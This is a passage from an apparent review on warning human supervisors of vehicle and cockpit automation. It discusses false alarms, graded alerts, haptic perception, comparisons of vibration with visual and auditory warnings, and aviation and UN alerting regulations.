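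One version of the aid was perfect. A second caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms, and a third raised no false alarms but missed 32 failures. Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials. Participants knew in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

When the aid correctly announced a failure, participants with the false-alarm-prone version took 1.69 seconds on average to respond. Those with the miss-prone version took 0.37 seconds, about as long as those with the perfect aid. Participants without any aid took 0.91 seconds, so the false alarms had made people slower to respond to a correct alert than they would have been with no aid. Participants with the false-alarm-prone aid still agreed with 93% of its correct alarms, and Dixon and colleagues suggest they were slow because they checked the gauge first.

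False alarms also reduced reliance. Even while the voice was silent, participants who had experienced them tracked the target worse than those with the perfect aid, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge when they had no need to. This extra checking could also help someone supervising automation, since it might catch an error that sets off no alert. Misses reduced reliance but had no measurable effect on compliance.

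In the experiment, false alarms added about 1.3 seconds to the response, a long delay given that the whole journey to the line in the lane-drift example takes 1.9 seconds. This happened even though 56% of the alerts were true, compared with 9% in the base-rate calculation. But failures were frequent and the gauge was hard to read, so checking it took longer than a glance at the road might.

In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) used dashcam footage to study early warnings and false alarms. In the first experiment, 46 drivers watched clips of one to five seconds that each contained a hazard, and pressed a key to report whether it was on the left or the right. In some clips, three beeps sounded between half a second before the hazard began and a tenth of a second after.

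Drivers responded faster with a beep at any of these times than with no beep. When the beep came half a second before the hazard, they responded on average 77 milliseconds after the hazard began, compared with 289 milliseconds when the beep came with the hazard. Responses with the earliest beep were about 400 milliseconds faster than with no beep, and accuracy fell by about three percentage points.

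In the second experiment, 48 other drivers watched clips, only half of which contained a hazard. One beep in five was a false alarm for one group, and one in two was for the other. The beeps came as the hazard began, a timing that had helped in the first experiment. Neither group detected hazards significantly faster or more accurately with the beeps.

False alarms are a plausible reason for the difference, but Song and Wolfe had also made hazards less common. The drivers had no other task and were about 93% accurate, so the beeps could not improve their accuracy much. A driver reading a message might have benefited more. Several simulator studies that Song and Wolfe cite found that warnings with false-alarm rates above 20% shortened braking times compared with no warning. Some experiments in which people tolerated false alarms had eight or fewer, so the participants may not have had time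 to stop trusting the system.

These experiments used sounds, and people might respond differently to false alarms they feel. But the base-rate arithmetic is the same for every modality, so a supervisor has little reason to act on a vibration that is almost always a false alarm.

### The case for graded alerts

An alert with a single threshold discards information because it produces the same buzz whether the evidence of an error barely crosses the threshold or is conclusive. A graded alert uses a mild signal for weak evidence and a strong one for strong evidence, so the supervisor has reason to respond quickly to the strong signal even if the mild one is often a false alarm.

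Suppose the detector in the base-rate example has a second, stricter threshold that catches 70 of the 100 errors with 20 false alarms in 100,000 intervals. Alerts that pass this threshold are strong, and 78% of them are true. The remaining 1,004 alerts are mild, and only 25 of them (2.5%) are true. The supervisor can now tell most of the true alerts from the rest, although the detector itself is no better than before.

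Graded alerts work only if the detector can separate strong evidence from weak. If it assigns the same confidence to real errors and false alarms, the strong alerts will be no more reliable than the mild ones. The supervisor must also be able to tell the levels apart without stopping to think. Evidence for a developing error often gets stronger with time, so the strong alert may come late. The mild alert would then give the most time to react, but people would have good reason to ignore it. A designer could use the mild alert to prompt a glance at the road and keep the strong one for errors that need an immediate takeover.

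### A 2026 experiment with silent failures

Thresholds and grades do not help if nothing detects the error. *From Awareness to Intent* tested whether continuous displays could help drivers catch such errors in a Level 2 car. The 48 participants, half men and half women, were aged 23 to 42, had held a licence for at least two years, and owned or knew about a car with driving automation.

The researchers projected information onto the driver's forward view. One group saw coloured boxes around the objects the automation had detected. Another saw a green line showing the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, with a shaded area for stopping. A third saw both displays, and a fourth saw neither. Half of each group drove by day and half by night, with six drivers in each combination.

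Every driver encountered six silent failures. Three involved hazards in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light. The other three involved hazards that were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian coming out from behind a parked car. During a failure, the box around the hazard was missing, the planned path ran through the hazard, or both occurred. The failures were identical for everyone because the researchers replayed a recording of their own drive as if the automation were driving.

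A takeover counted as successful if the driver turned the wheel more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake more than 10% of the way in the roughly ten seconds before the collision. The simulator then paused and skipped the rest of the event. The experiment therefore measured whether and when drivers intervened, but not whether their steering or braking would have avoided the crash. After each event, participants rated their awareness of the situation, trust and sense of safety. The researchers also recorded brain and muscle activity.

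Drivers took over in 186 of 218 recorded events (about 85%), with an average of 1.1 seconds to spare. The results do not cover every event, since six for each of 48 drivers would make 288. Drivers took over less often at night and when the hazard was hidden at first. They also had about 0.6 seconds less to spare at night than during the day, and about 1.1 seconds less with a hidden hazard than with a visible one.

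The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. The researchers calculated that, with 12 drivers per display, they had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a useful one.

*From Awareness to Intent* did find an indirect effect. All three displays were associated with higher self-rated awareness in this analysis, and drivers who rated their awareness higher took over successfully more often. The paper interprets this as evidence that the displays work by improving awareness. But participants rated their awareness after each event, when they knew whether they had intervened. A driver who has just braked for a pedestrian may report having been aware partly because of that success. The paper acknowledges that knowing the outcome can influence the ratings.

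In direct comparisons, awareness ratings were higher with the boxes alone than with no display or with both displays together, possibly because the combined display was too cluttered. The comparison of day and night is less clear, because awareness was higher at night according to the paper's discussion but lower according to its results tables.

Drivers who saw the car's planned path rated their trust about 16 points higher than drivers who had no display, and those who saw both displays rated it 21 points higher. The average across all drivers was 46. They gave these ratings after the automation had failed, and seeing the path had not significantly improved their takeovers. A display that makes people trust a car more without helping them catch its errors could encourage complacency.

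The researchers tested only visual displays, and they left out faults in the car's controls and sudden shutdowns of the automation. A moving wheel or pedal could convey some of what the planned path showed, but the boxes would be harder to replace with haptic signals. If a seat vibrated for every pedestrian the automation detected, the sign of an undetected pedestrian would be the absence of a vibration.

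In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, drivers could feel the failure because the automation turned the steering wheel towards a motorcycle. The 24 drivers used haptic shared control in some trials and traded control in others. Under traded control, the automation gave the driver full control once the driver's turning force passed a small threshold.

Drivers reacted sooner with shared control than with traded control, and kept a longer minimum time to collision. However, the researchers counted a reaction as starting at the first opposing forces in shared control, but at the change of authority in traded control. This may explain part of the difference in reaction time, but it does not affect the time to collision. The automation turned the wheel in both arrangements, so the experiment cannot show how much it helped drivers to feel the wrong command.

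## Touch compared with sight and sound, in experiments and in regulations

Touch has a clear advantage over sight in getting a supervisor to notice a signal, because a driver who is reading a message can overlook a dashboard icon but stays in contact with the seat. Its advantage over sound is much less certain. Touch also has weaknesses, one of which appears just as the supervisor starts to move the controls.

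### How the skin senses vibration

According to a NATO report on tactile displays, four main kinds of receptor in the skin respond to touch:

| Receptor | What it responds to |
|---|---|
| Meissner's corpuscles | Vibration from 10 to 100 Hz |
| Pacinian corpuscles | Vibration from 40 to 600 Hz, best at about 250 Hz |
| Merkel's discs | Pressure straight into the skin, changing slowly (below 5 Hz) |
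| Ruffini's endings | Steady pressure and sideways stretching |

Meissner's and Pacinian corpuscles respond only while the skin is moving, so they are well suited to detecting vibration. The other two receptor types keep responding for as long as the pressure lasts, so a person can feel that a control is still pressing against their hand.

People can feel a 200 Hz vibration on the trunk when it moves the skin by only 0.002 to 0.004 mm. The palm is most sensitive at about 250 Hz and the hairy skin of the forearm at about 220 Hz, but the forearm needs a stronger vibration than the palm.

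Clothing weakens a vibration before it reaches the skin. *Vibrotactile Alerting to Prevent Accidents in Highway Construction Work Zones* (Yang and Roofigari-Esfahan, 2023) describes alerts built into road workers' safety vests, using motors that vibrate at 15 times the acceleration of gravity. The smaller motors in earlier studies reached 2 to 7.5 times gravity and worked well on bare skin or over thin cloth.

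To convey messages through vibration, a designer needs to know which differences people can feel. Psychologists express this as a Weber fraction, the smallest noticeable change divided by the starting level. For the strength of a vibration burst it is about 0.20, so people can just notice when a second burst is about 20% stronger than the first. In research reviewed in a NATO report, this fraction held over a tenfold range of amplitude, which leaves room for about 12 noticeable steps. The report still recommends no more than four levels of strength.

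A supervisor has to identify a burst of vibration from memory, which is harder than noticing a difference between two bursts. Identifying a location is also harder than noticing a difference. People can tell apart two vibrating points about 3 cm from each other on the torso, but they can reliably name the position of a single vibrating motor around the waist only if there are no more than about seven possible positions. These limits easily allow an alert with a mild and a strong level, but probably not a code with a dozen messages, at least for someone who rarely feels it.

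### How people feel a force or a movement

Receptors in the muscles respond to stretching and its speed, while receptors in the tendons respond to load. Engineers usually specify the load on a steering wheel as torque, the turning effect around the centre. Newberry (2007), in *Driver perception of steady-state steering feel*, had people match a reference on a fixed wheel and on one that could turn, and found force more intuitive than torque. This makes sense because the hands are at the rim. A torque of 3 newton metres (Nm) produces a force of 15 newtons at the rim of a wheel with a 20 cm radius, but 20 newtons if the radius is 15 cm, so two cars with the same torque setting can feel different.

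*Steering Wheel Torque Rendering* describes an experiment in which 18 people compared torques around reference levels of 1, 3 and 5 Nm, both clockwise and anticlockwise, to measure just-noticeable differences. If the just-noticeable difference follows Weber's law, it grows in proportion to the reference torque. Assuming it is 15%, a driver would notice a change of 0.15 Nm when the wheel is already pulling with 1 Nm, but would need a change of 0.75 Nm at 5 Nm. A small steering error would then be harder to feel in a bend, where the wheel is already pulling, than on a straight road.

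All these thresholds make supervisors seem more sensitive than they are at work. A just-noticeable difference is commonly defined as the change that people detect half the time, and the people in such experiments are waiting for it. A signal meant for someone whose attention is elsewhere needs to be several times stronger.

### Does touch avoid competition with sight?

The main theoretical argument for haptic alerts comes from multiple resource theory, which the psychologist Christopher Wickens developed. It treats attention as several limited resources. Two tasks draw on different resources if they use different senses, if one is spatial and the other verbal, or if one involves perceiving and thinking while the other involves responding. Tasks interfere when together they need more of one resource than the person has.

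A driver who reads a message while supervising a car already has two tasks that need sight, and a warning icon adds a third. The theory predicts that the driver will notice a vibration sooner than an icon and that the vibration will interfere less with reading. It doesn't predict a similar benefit for the takeover, because the driver still has to look at the road to find out what is wrong.

*Multi-modal Interruptions on Primary Task* reports that researchers have tested the theory mainly with sight and hearing, and cites two studies in favour of extending it to touch. Scerra and Brill (2016) paired a tactile counting task with a second task that people saw, heard or felt, and their results supported including touch. Grane and Bengtsson (2011) found that a haptic interface reduced the visual load of multitasking.

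An experiment by Lu and Sarter, in *Tactile Change Blindness in an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control Task*, also partly fits the theory. Twenty students acted as drone controllers with nine video feeds. Each wore 12 small motors on their back, arranged to match the positions of the feeds. In the tactile trials, the motors for one feed pulsed for 8.5 seconds, and the students reported whether the pulses became stronger. They detected 85% of the changes when this was their only task, and 96% when they also had to search the video for soldiers and tanks.

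The theory explains why the visual search did no harm, but not why detection improved. Detection may have improved because the students searched the feed that corresponded to the pulsing motors, so both tasks drew their attention to the same place. A driver looking at a phone while the seat vibrates would not have this advantage.

Sight and touch are not completely separate either. Gallace and colleagues (2006), whom Lu and Sarter cite, found that brief visual disturbances can impair the detection of tactile changes. In the drone task, however, bursts of visual "static" did not stop students from noticing tactile changes.

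People may also respond quickly to touch because a sudden vibration is hard to ignore and pulls them away from what they are doing. The signal would then work by interfering with the other task, whereas under multiple resource theory it works because the two tasks don't interfere. An experiment can separate these explanations only if it measures performance on both tasks, and many warning studies record only how fast people brake. The distinction matters a good deal for mild alerts, which will often be false, but hardly matters in an emergency, when the driver ought to drop the other task anyway.

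### Sixteen drivers and three kinds of warning

Scott and Gray compared touch, sight and sound directly in *Comparison of Driver Brake Reaction Times to Multimodal Rear-End Collision Warnings*. Sixteen people followed a car in a driving simulator and tried to stay two seconds behind it. The lead car sped up, slowed down and sometimes braked to a stop at 6 m/s². The drivers listened to music of their choice, and there was oncoming traffic.

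The visual warning was a triangle of red lights below the driver's line of sight, opposite the speedometer. The auditory warning was a 500 Hz tone, and the tactile warning came from three motors on a belt across the abdomen. Each signal lasted 0.2 seconds and repeated every second. For half the drivers, the warnings started when a collision was three seconds away at the current closing speed, and for the other half when it was five seconds away. Each driver experienced all three warnings and a condition with no warning.

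Drivers braked sooner with each warning than with none, and sooner with the vibration than with the lights. Scott and Gray used a test that divides each difference between two average reaction times by the same standard error, so the resulting statistic, *q*, is proportional to the time saved. Compared with no warning, *q* was 4.3 for the lights, 7.0 for the tone and 9.8 for the vibration. The tone therefore saved about 71% as much time as the vibration did, and the lights about 44%.

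Subtracting the second figure from the third gives a *q* of about 2.8 for vibration against tone, below the roughly 3.8 needed for significance with four conditions and this many drivers. The paper's conclusion that tactile warnings capture attention better than visual or auditory ones is therefore well supported only for the comparison with visual warnings.

Among the drivers who got their warning at three seconds, none of the conditions differed significantly, although this group had only eight people. By then the car ahead was probably so close that they could see the danger. Scott and Gray also mention that drivers may have braked just to stop the vibration. Six of the 16 drivers liked the vibration least, and some called it annoying or stressful, while five liked it best. Braking by reflex to stop the vibration would be useful if braking is always right, but less useful for a supervisor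 who may need to steer.

These drivers were controlling the car and had their eyes on the road, so they were not supervisors. A person watching a video in an automated car has more to gain from a non-visual warning than they did.

### What the meta-analyses add

A meta-analysis pools many experiments, so its results depend less on any one simulator or belt. *The Effectiveness of Unimodal and Multimodal Warnings on Drivers’ Response Time* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 308 studies from 60 articles. It reports effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average response times divided by the spread of the individual times. If the times follow a normal distribution, *g* can be converted into the chance that a randomly chosen response in the first condition is faster than one in the second, with 50% meaning no difference.

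| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval | Chance that the first is faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and no warning | 0.98 | 0.34 to 1.61 | 76% |
| Touch and no warning | 0.77 | 0.22 to 1.32 | 71% |
| Touch and sight | 0.74 | 0.11 to 1.37 | 70% |

Visual warnings produced no significant benefit over no warning. Sound had a slightly higher estimate than touch, but their confidence intervals overlap too much to rank them. The intervals are also wide for an analysis of this size, which suggests that the details of a warning matter at least as much as its modality.

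*A Meta-Analysis of Vibrotactile and Visual Information Displays for Improving Task Performance* (Prewett, Elliott and colleagues, 2012), one of two older analyses that looked beyond driving, covers 45 studies. Adding vibration to a task or to existing visual cues improved people's performance. Vibration could also replace a visual alert, but it could not effectively replace a visual cue that showed a direction, so the advantage of touch depends on how much information the signal has to convey.

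*Supporting Interruption Management and Multimodal Interface Design* (Lu, Wickens and colleagues, 2013) presents three meta-analyses of how people perform when an interrupting task arrives through different senses. Lu and Sarter cite it for the conclusion that touch is better suited to simple cues.

The most relevant analysis for supervisors is *Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026). It covers 19 studies of takeover requests, in which an automated car signaled a driver busy with another task to take control. Haptic requests generally drew faster responses than visual ones, especially when the other task was visually demanding, as multiple resource theory predicts. Signals to the hands often drew faster responses than signals through the seat, though this depended on circumstances such as whether the driver's hands were on the wheel.

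Auditory alerts also work well in automated cars. *Effects of User Interfaces on Take-Over Performance*, a review of 25 studies, found that short takeover times were consistently associated with urgent auditory requests. The urgency may explain some of this, since alerts can differ in intensity as well as modality. In a study by Yang and Roofigari-Esfahan, 17 people standing in a virtual road construction site pressed a button 43.6% faster in response to a vibration than to a buzzer. This is weak evidence that touch is faster than hearing, because the vibration came from an unusually powerful motor and the buzzer had to compete with construction noise. It is still good evidence for putting motors in road workers' vests.

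A fair comparison of touch, sight and sound would first adjust the signals until people judge them equally intense. But a designer choosing an alert for a noisy cockpit may instead need to know which signal pilots will notice there, at a strength they will tolerate.

### People who only watched

Few comparisons involve people whose only task is to supervise. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports one. Eighteen participants monitored a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone while up to three other vehicles converged on the monitored vehicle. They used four camera views, a vest with 40 motors that vibrated to mark the position of each approaching vehicle, or both. The screens were blank in the vest-only condition.

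After each trial, participants rated their own awareness. For the car, the average score was 21.3 with the cameras, 23.7 with the vest and 25.5 with both. For the drone, it was 16.0 with the cameras, 21.5 with the vest and 21.5 with both. Workload ratings did not differ significantly between the three interfaces.

People with blank screens felt more aware of the traffic than people who could see it, partly because of how awareness was scored. The score adds ratings of understanding and available attention, then subtracts ratings of how demanding the situation was, and a blank screen makes a situation look less complicated. On understanding alone, the vest did not differ significantly from the cameras, and the two together were better than either alone.

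The interfaces also gave different information. The vest indicated exactly where each hazard was, whereas in the camera condition participants had to find it. A fairer visual condition would have put an arrow on the screen. Participants could also take as long as they liked to answer, although the vehicles needed only about 3.3 seconds to cover the 50 metres to the participant's car or drone. The study suggests that supervisors find accurate haptic cues helpful, but does not show whether they would act on them in time.

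### When a second signal helps

Designers often send the same message through two senses. In *Effectiveness of Bimodal Versus Unimodal Alerts for Distracted Drivers* (Lewis, Penaranda and colleagues), 22 people drove a simulator while doing a memory task, and braked sooner when signals used two senses instead of one. *Assessing Cognitive Workload and Driver Performance* found that drivers responded better to takeover requests when vibration or air pressure in the steering wheel was added to a sound than when the sound was used alone. *Improving target detection in visual search through the augmenting multi-sensory cues* (Hancock, Mercado and colleagues, 2013), a study of 60 people, found that tactile and auditory cues together improved the search for targets across several screens compared with no cue.

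The simplest explanation is a race. The person responds to whichever signal registers first, and the faster of two times is on average shorter than either alone. Suppose responses to a vibration average 600 ms with a standard deviation of 100 ms, and responses to a tone have the same distribution. If the two vary independently, the average for both together is:

600 − 100/√π ≈ 544 ms

The second signal saves 56 ms. If it is instead an icon that people take 800 ms on average to notice, with the same spread, it saves only about 5 ms, because people rarely notice the icon first. This may be why Zhu and colleagues found that people responded faster to sound and touch together than to single-sense warnings, but not significantly faster to warnings in all three senses than to warnings in two.

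A second signal can do more to prevent misses. If a supervisor misses 10% of vibrations and 10% of tones, and the misses are independent, only 1% of paired alerts go unnoticed. The benefit is smaller when the same cause makes the supervisor miss both signals. Pairing helps when loud music hides the tone, because the music doesn't affect the vibration, but a driver who has fallen asleep may miss both.

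Sending an alert through two senses doesn't help when the detector misses an error, and it doesn't shorten the time needed to work out what the alert means. It doesn't prevent false alarms either, and it makes them harder to tolerate.

### Where touch fails

The most obvious weakness of haptic alerts is that people must be in contact with the device to feel them. Drivers cannot feel an alert through the steering wheel when their hands are off it, or through motors in the backrest when they lean forward. A light or a tone still reaches people who have moved.

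Prolonged vibration also makes the skin less sensitive, a process called adaptation. NATO reports that it typically begins when a vibration lasts longer than about 0.2 seconds. After about 25 minutes of continuous vibration, a vibration must be 17 decibels stronger to be felt, or about seven times the amplitude. Recovery takes about half as long as the exposure. Short pulses largely avoid the problem, and if each pause is three times as long as the pulse, adaptation may not occur.

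Pauses don't prevent habituation, in which people stop paying attention to a repeated signal that they can still feel. For both reasons, the report recommends leaving the motors off while everything is normal. This is easy with a triggered alert, but a seat that vibrated constantly to show that the automation was working would have both problems.

Other vibrations can mask an alert. Masking is strongest when the two stimuli are close together on the body and in time, but with vibration patterns it can last for up to 1.2 seconds after the first stimulus began. A jolt from a pothole might therefore interfere with a patterned alert that came a second later. Masking occurs mainly between vibrations that act on the same receptors, so a 250 Hz alert is partly protected from a 20 Hz shake, which acts largely on different ones.

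The hardest weakness of touch to design around is tactile change blindness, the failure to notice a change in a vibration because something else touched the skin at the same moment. Lu and Sarter's drone experiment was mainly about this failure. In some trials, a burst of tactile "static" came just as the pulses grew stronger. The students detected only 48% of the changes when the static came from all the motors at once, and 52% when it came from only some of them. Without static, they detected 85% or 96%, depending on whether they were also searching the video.

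The increase in strength was large, from a motor gain of 0.3 to 0.65, and all the students had reached at least 90% accuracy in practice. People may therefore miss a change half the time if the vehicle shakes at the wrong moment, even when that change is easy to feel in a quiet laboratory.

Visual static did not impair the detection of visual changes in the same experiment, but this does not show that touch is more prone to change blindness than sight. The visual change raised the brightness of a whole video feed by a factor of 18, and Lu and Sarter suggest that a change this broad is easier to notice than the local ones in most earlier studies.

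A person's own movements can have a similar effect. People are generally less sensitive to touch on a limb that they are moving, and according to research by Gallace and colleagues (2009) that Lu and Sarter cite, pressing a button or turning a steering wheel can cause tactile change blindness. Suppose that during a takeover, a seat vibrates gently to make the driver look up, and then more strongly on the left to show where the danger is. The driver may miss the second vibration if it comes as they start to turn the wheel. It is safer to give all the information the driver needs before their hands start to move, and to signal later changes through another sense as well.

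### What the regulations require

Aviation rules reflect the weakness of purely visual warnings and the case for redundancy. Under US regulation 14 CFR 25.207, the pilots of a transport aeroplane must get a clear and distinctive warning before a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The warning can come from a device or from the aeroplane's natural behaviour, such as buffeting that the pilots feel. A visual device that requires the crew's attention inside the cockpit is not acceptable by itself. The rule does not require a warning that pilots can feel, although many aeroplanes use a shaking control column.

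A more general rule, 14 CFR 25.1322, covers alerts to the flight crew. Warnings and cautions both require immediate awareness, but a warning requires an immediate response and a caution a later one. Both must attract attention through at least two of the senses of sight, hearing and touch, so a vibration can replace a light or a sound, but not both.

The autopilot disengagement warning is one of the most important alerts for a supervising pilot. 14 CFR 25.1329 requires it to be both visual and auditory, so a designer may add vibration but cannot substitute it for either signal.

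For cars, UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive at Level 3 on motorways and similar roads. When such a system needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand, which must start with a visual signal plus sound, touch or both. Within four seconds the demand must intensify and include a continuous or intermittent haptic warning, unless the car is standing still. If the driver doesn't respond, the car may begin a manoeuvre to minimise risk, such as stopping in its lane, but normally no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began. Touch is therefore compulsory for at least the last six of those ten seconds. The regulation permits vibration from the start, and manufacturers would do well to use it, since a driver at Level 3 may be watching a film.

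UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged and, if not, to issue a request to put the hands on the wheel or look at the road. These requests have a visual component, and by the time they escalate they must also use sound or touch, whichever the manufacturer chooses.

| Rule | Occasion | Sight | Hearing | Touch |
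|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 CFR 25.207 | Approaching stall | Not sufficient alone | Permitted | Permitted |
| 14 CFR 25.1322 | Warnings and cautions | One of at least two senses | One of at least two senses | One of at least two senses |
| 14 CFR 25.1329 | Autopilot disengages | Required | Required | Permitted as an addition |
| UN Regulation 157 | Car requests a takeover | Required | Required at the start unless touch is used | Required within four seconds, unless the car is stationary |
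| UN Regulation 171 | Driver is disengaged | Required | Required on escalation unless touch is used | Required on escalation unless sound is used |

The UN amends both car regulations from time to time, so the wording that applies to a model depends on which version it was approved under.

The takeover request in Regulation 157 depends on the car detecting that it needs the driver. The engagement warnings in Regulation 171 respond to the driver's hands and eyes, so they can also come before a silent failure.

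## Vibration alerts

UN Regulation 157 requires a haptic warning when an automated car needs its driver, but lets the manufacturer decide whether the warning is continuous or intermittent. The manufacturer also chooses which part of the body to vibrate, the strength and frequency of the vibration, the length and rhythm of the pulses, and, if there are several motors, the spatial pattern. Each choice can carry information. For example, a buzz on the left might mean a hazard on the left, and faster pulses might mean greater danger.

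### Body site

The motor has to stay in contact with the body, preferably with a part that isn't busy. A car seat does this fairly well, and the driver doesn't have to wear anything. Wearable motors can follow a supervisor around a room, but they have to be tolerable to wear. *Augmenting Critical Care Patient Monitoring Using Wearable Technology* (Andrade, Quinlan and colleagues, 2021) reviews ten studies of vibrating displays for clinicians who watch patients' vital signs. In one early study, nine of the ten people who tried a display on the forearm reported some discomfort, such as numbness from the tight straps. Some later designers moved the motors to the upper arm, partly because hospitals in the UK and Australia require staff to be bare below the elbows.

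The location of a vibration can also convey information. A motor on the left arm might stand for a patient's blood oxygen and one on the right for heart rate. The clinician has to learn that code, whereas a driver needs little explanation to understand that a buzz on the left means a car on the left.

### Strength, frequency and pulses

Designers can use vibration strength to convey urgency, with at most about four levels. The same vibration feels stronger to some people than to others. In *Sensing What You Do Not See*, Rurenko, Anuragi and colleagues (2025) tested a vest with nine motors on the upper back and adjusted the motors for each wearer. A vibrating car seat would have to work through both thin trousers and a long winter coat.

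A vibration alert can show which way a reading is moving by changing strength as it plays. Andrade and colleagues describe a display by Gomes and colleagues that gives eight half-second vibrations. The vibrations grow stronger if a vital sign is rising, grow weaker if it is falling and stay the same if it is returning to normal. Nineteen clinicians identified at least 90% of these signals correctly. The clinicians only had to compare each vibration with the one before, but the alert takes at least four seconds.

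The frequency of a vibration is how many times the motor moves back and forth each second, not how often the pulses come. Frequency seems to be a poor way to convey urgency. Rurenko and colleagues asked 21 people to rate the urgency of vibrations between 200 and 300 Hz, and frequency significantly affected only three people's ratings. Two of them rated higher frequencies as more urgent, and the third rated them as less urgent. A designer can therefore choose the frequency people feel most easily and use something else to convey urgency.

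In the same experiment, nearly all participants rated shorter bursts as more urgent. The correlations between burst length and urgency ranged from −0.33 to −0.95. However, the researchers shortened the intervals between bursts in the same proportion, so signals with shorter bursts also had a faster tempo. Participants may have been responding to the tempo rather than the burst length.

Earlier work on rhythm supports this reading. *Supporting the changing driver's task* (Van den Beukel, van der Voort and Eger, 2016) describes research by Baldwin and Lewis (2014) on how urgent and annoying people find different signals. Designers could make an intermittent vibration feel much more urgent with only a small increase in annoyance. But a signal that feels too urgent startles people, and they respond less well.

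### Spatial patterns

Several motors vibrating one after another can feel like something moving across the skin, which might suit warnings about moving hazards. Rurenko and colleagues compared these moving patterns with a simpler cue, in which a single motor marked the hazard's direction. Twenty people wore a vibrating vest in a virtual construction site, where they searched for letters, did sums or memorised digits while objects approached from outside their view. Ten received single-motor cues and ten received moving patterns.

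The group with single-motor cues found 71% of the objects, compared with 46.3% for the group with moving patterns, and found them 2.5 seconds sooner on average. The comparison was not quite fair, because the researchers gave the single-motor group a diagram of what each location meant and made sure they could tell the motors apart. They told the other group only that the signal indicated a direction of motion.

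Moving patterns also take time to play. In the researchers' standard pattern, three groups of motors start half a second apart and each vibrates for 1.69 seconds. One pass therefore lasts about 2.7 seconds, which is longer than the 1.9 seconds the car takes to reach the line in the earlier lane-drift example.

An experiment with vibrating car seats by Petermeijer and colleagues (2017), described in the doctoral thesis *Buzz Buzz* (Pandey, 2021), supports this finding. It compared static and moving vibrations as takeover requests. Drivers turned their heads and eyes, touched the wheel and began steering sooner with static vibrations. Together, the two results are a good reason to prefer a simple location to a moving pattern when time is short.

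Even with single-motor cues, participants first turned the correct way only 54% to 66% of the time, depending on the task. Among the moving patterns, the one for an object coming from above drew the fastest reactions, but participants found only about one in five of those objects. This pattern would have seemed the best of them if the experiment had measured only reaction time. The vest always warned correctly, and participants only had to look at the object, so the results apply to locating hazards that a detector has already found.

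### "Look now" and "this is what's wrong"

The simplest vibration alert signals the supervisor to look. It needs no code and works for any error, but the supervisor then has to find the problem. A more specific message, such as "the car is drifting left", could shorten the search, but the detector has to identify the error as well as detect it, and the supervisor has to decode the message while busy with something else.

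Sarter, in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*, distinguishes alarms, where the designer has already decided that people should drop what they are doing, from other interruptions, where people must decide whether and when to respond. To make that decision, they need to know how important the interruption is, ideally without turning away from their current task.

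Hameed, Ferris and colleagues (2009), in *Using Informative Peripheral Visual and Tactile Cues*, tested how much of this information people can take from a vibration. Thirty engineering students checked sums on a screen. Every so often, a motor on one of three fingers announced a job in a simulated water system. The vibration had three parts, and the students reported what they thought each one meant:

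| Information | Code | Vibrations read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Which of three subsystems needs attention | Which finger vibrates | 93.7% |
| Low, medium or high importance | About 1, 5 or 15 pulses a second | 90.1% |
| Short or long job | Vibration lasts about 3 or 6 seconds | 83.1% |

The students noticed 99.2% of the vibrations but read all three parts of the message correctly only 70.7% of the time. The second figure also includes an equivalent set of flashing lights, which people read about as well. It is about what we would expect if mistakes on each part were independent, since 0.937 × 0.901 × 0.831 is about 0.70. Each part added to a message gives people another chance to misread it. The code for the length of the job is also slow, because people can't tell a three-second vibration from a six-second one until three seconds have passed.

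Suppose that a message saves half a second of searching if the supervisor reads it correctly, and costs a full second if they misread it and look in the wrong place. If they read it correctly 70.7% of the time, the average saving is:

0.707 × 0.5 − 0.293 × 1 ≈ 0.06 s

Even a slight delay in decoding the message would cancel out that saving. If the message gives only a location, and the supervisor reads it correctly 93.7% of the time, the average saving rises to about 0.4 seconds. The time penalties used here are assumed, but they show why a short message can be more useful than a detailed one.

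Detail is more useful when there is time to act on it. When the students correctly read a job's importance from the alert, they switched to 93% of the important jobs and only 1% of the unimportant ones, as instructed. An alert that only signaled them to look would have interrupted them for every job.

The experiment is weaker evidence that touch itself helps. The students noticed 83.3% of interruptions signalled by an exclamation mark on a small icon, and 99.2% of those signalled by either a flashing light or a vibration, so much of the improvement came from using a more conspicuous signal. Vibration interfered less with the main task. Accuracy on the sums fell from 97.4% to 93.8% with a flashing light and from 96.9% to 95.8% with a vibration on the finger. The students kept their hands still on a table and were interrupted in half of all trials, so conditions for noticing a vibration were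 close to ideal.

### Pilots and uncommanded mode changes

Sklar and Sarter (1999) tested vibration on people supervising cockpit automation. An autopilot has modes, such as climbing or holding an altitude, and can switch between them without a command from the pilot. The change appears mainly on a visual display. According to Sarter, pilots often miss these changes and are later surprised by what the aircraft does.

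The participants were 21 certified flight instructors who averaged more than 600 hours of flying experience. They used a desktop simulator of a modern aircraft, and their workload ranged from only watching the autopilot fly to actively managing the automation. They also had to notice other events, such as nearby traffic. A third received only the usual visual cues about mode changes, a third only a vibration on the wrist, and a third both.

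Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) reports that pilots with only visual cues noticed 83% of the changes, while pilots in both vibration groups noticed nearly all of them. In one case, the pilots with vibration responded in about two seconds, compared with five seconds for those who relied on sight. For most other events, the vibration groups were about one second faster.

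The advantage of vibration was greatest when the pilots were busiest. Sarter reports that they then detected almost every change with vibration, and that it did not make them worse at keeping to the flight path or noticing traffic. In a companion study, pilots who received lights at the edge of their vision detected more changes than with the usual display, but still missed a considerable number. This result differs from that of Hameed and colleagues, perhaps because pilots look around the cockpit, while the students looked at the middle of one screen.

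The vibration also indicated which kind of mode change had occurred. One kind set off a motor on the inner wrist and another set off a motor on the outer wrist. Pilots confused the two in only 7 of 168 cases, or about 4%.

Pilots sometimes missed a vibration when they were using the arm with the motor on it, for example to operate the aircraft's controls. A motor on the torso might avoid this, although the aircraft's own vibration could still interfere.

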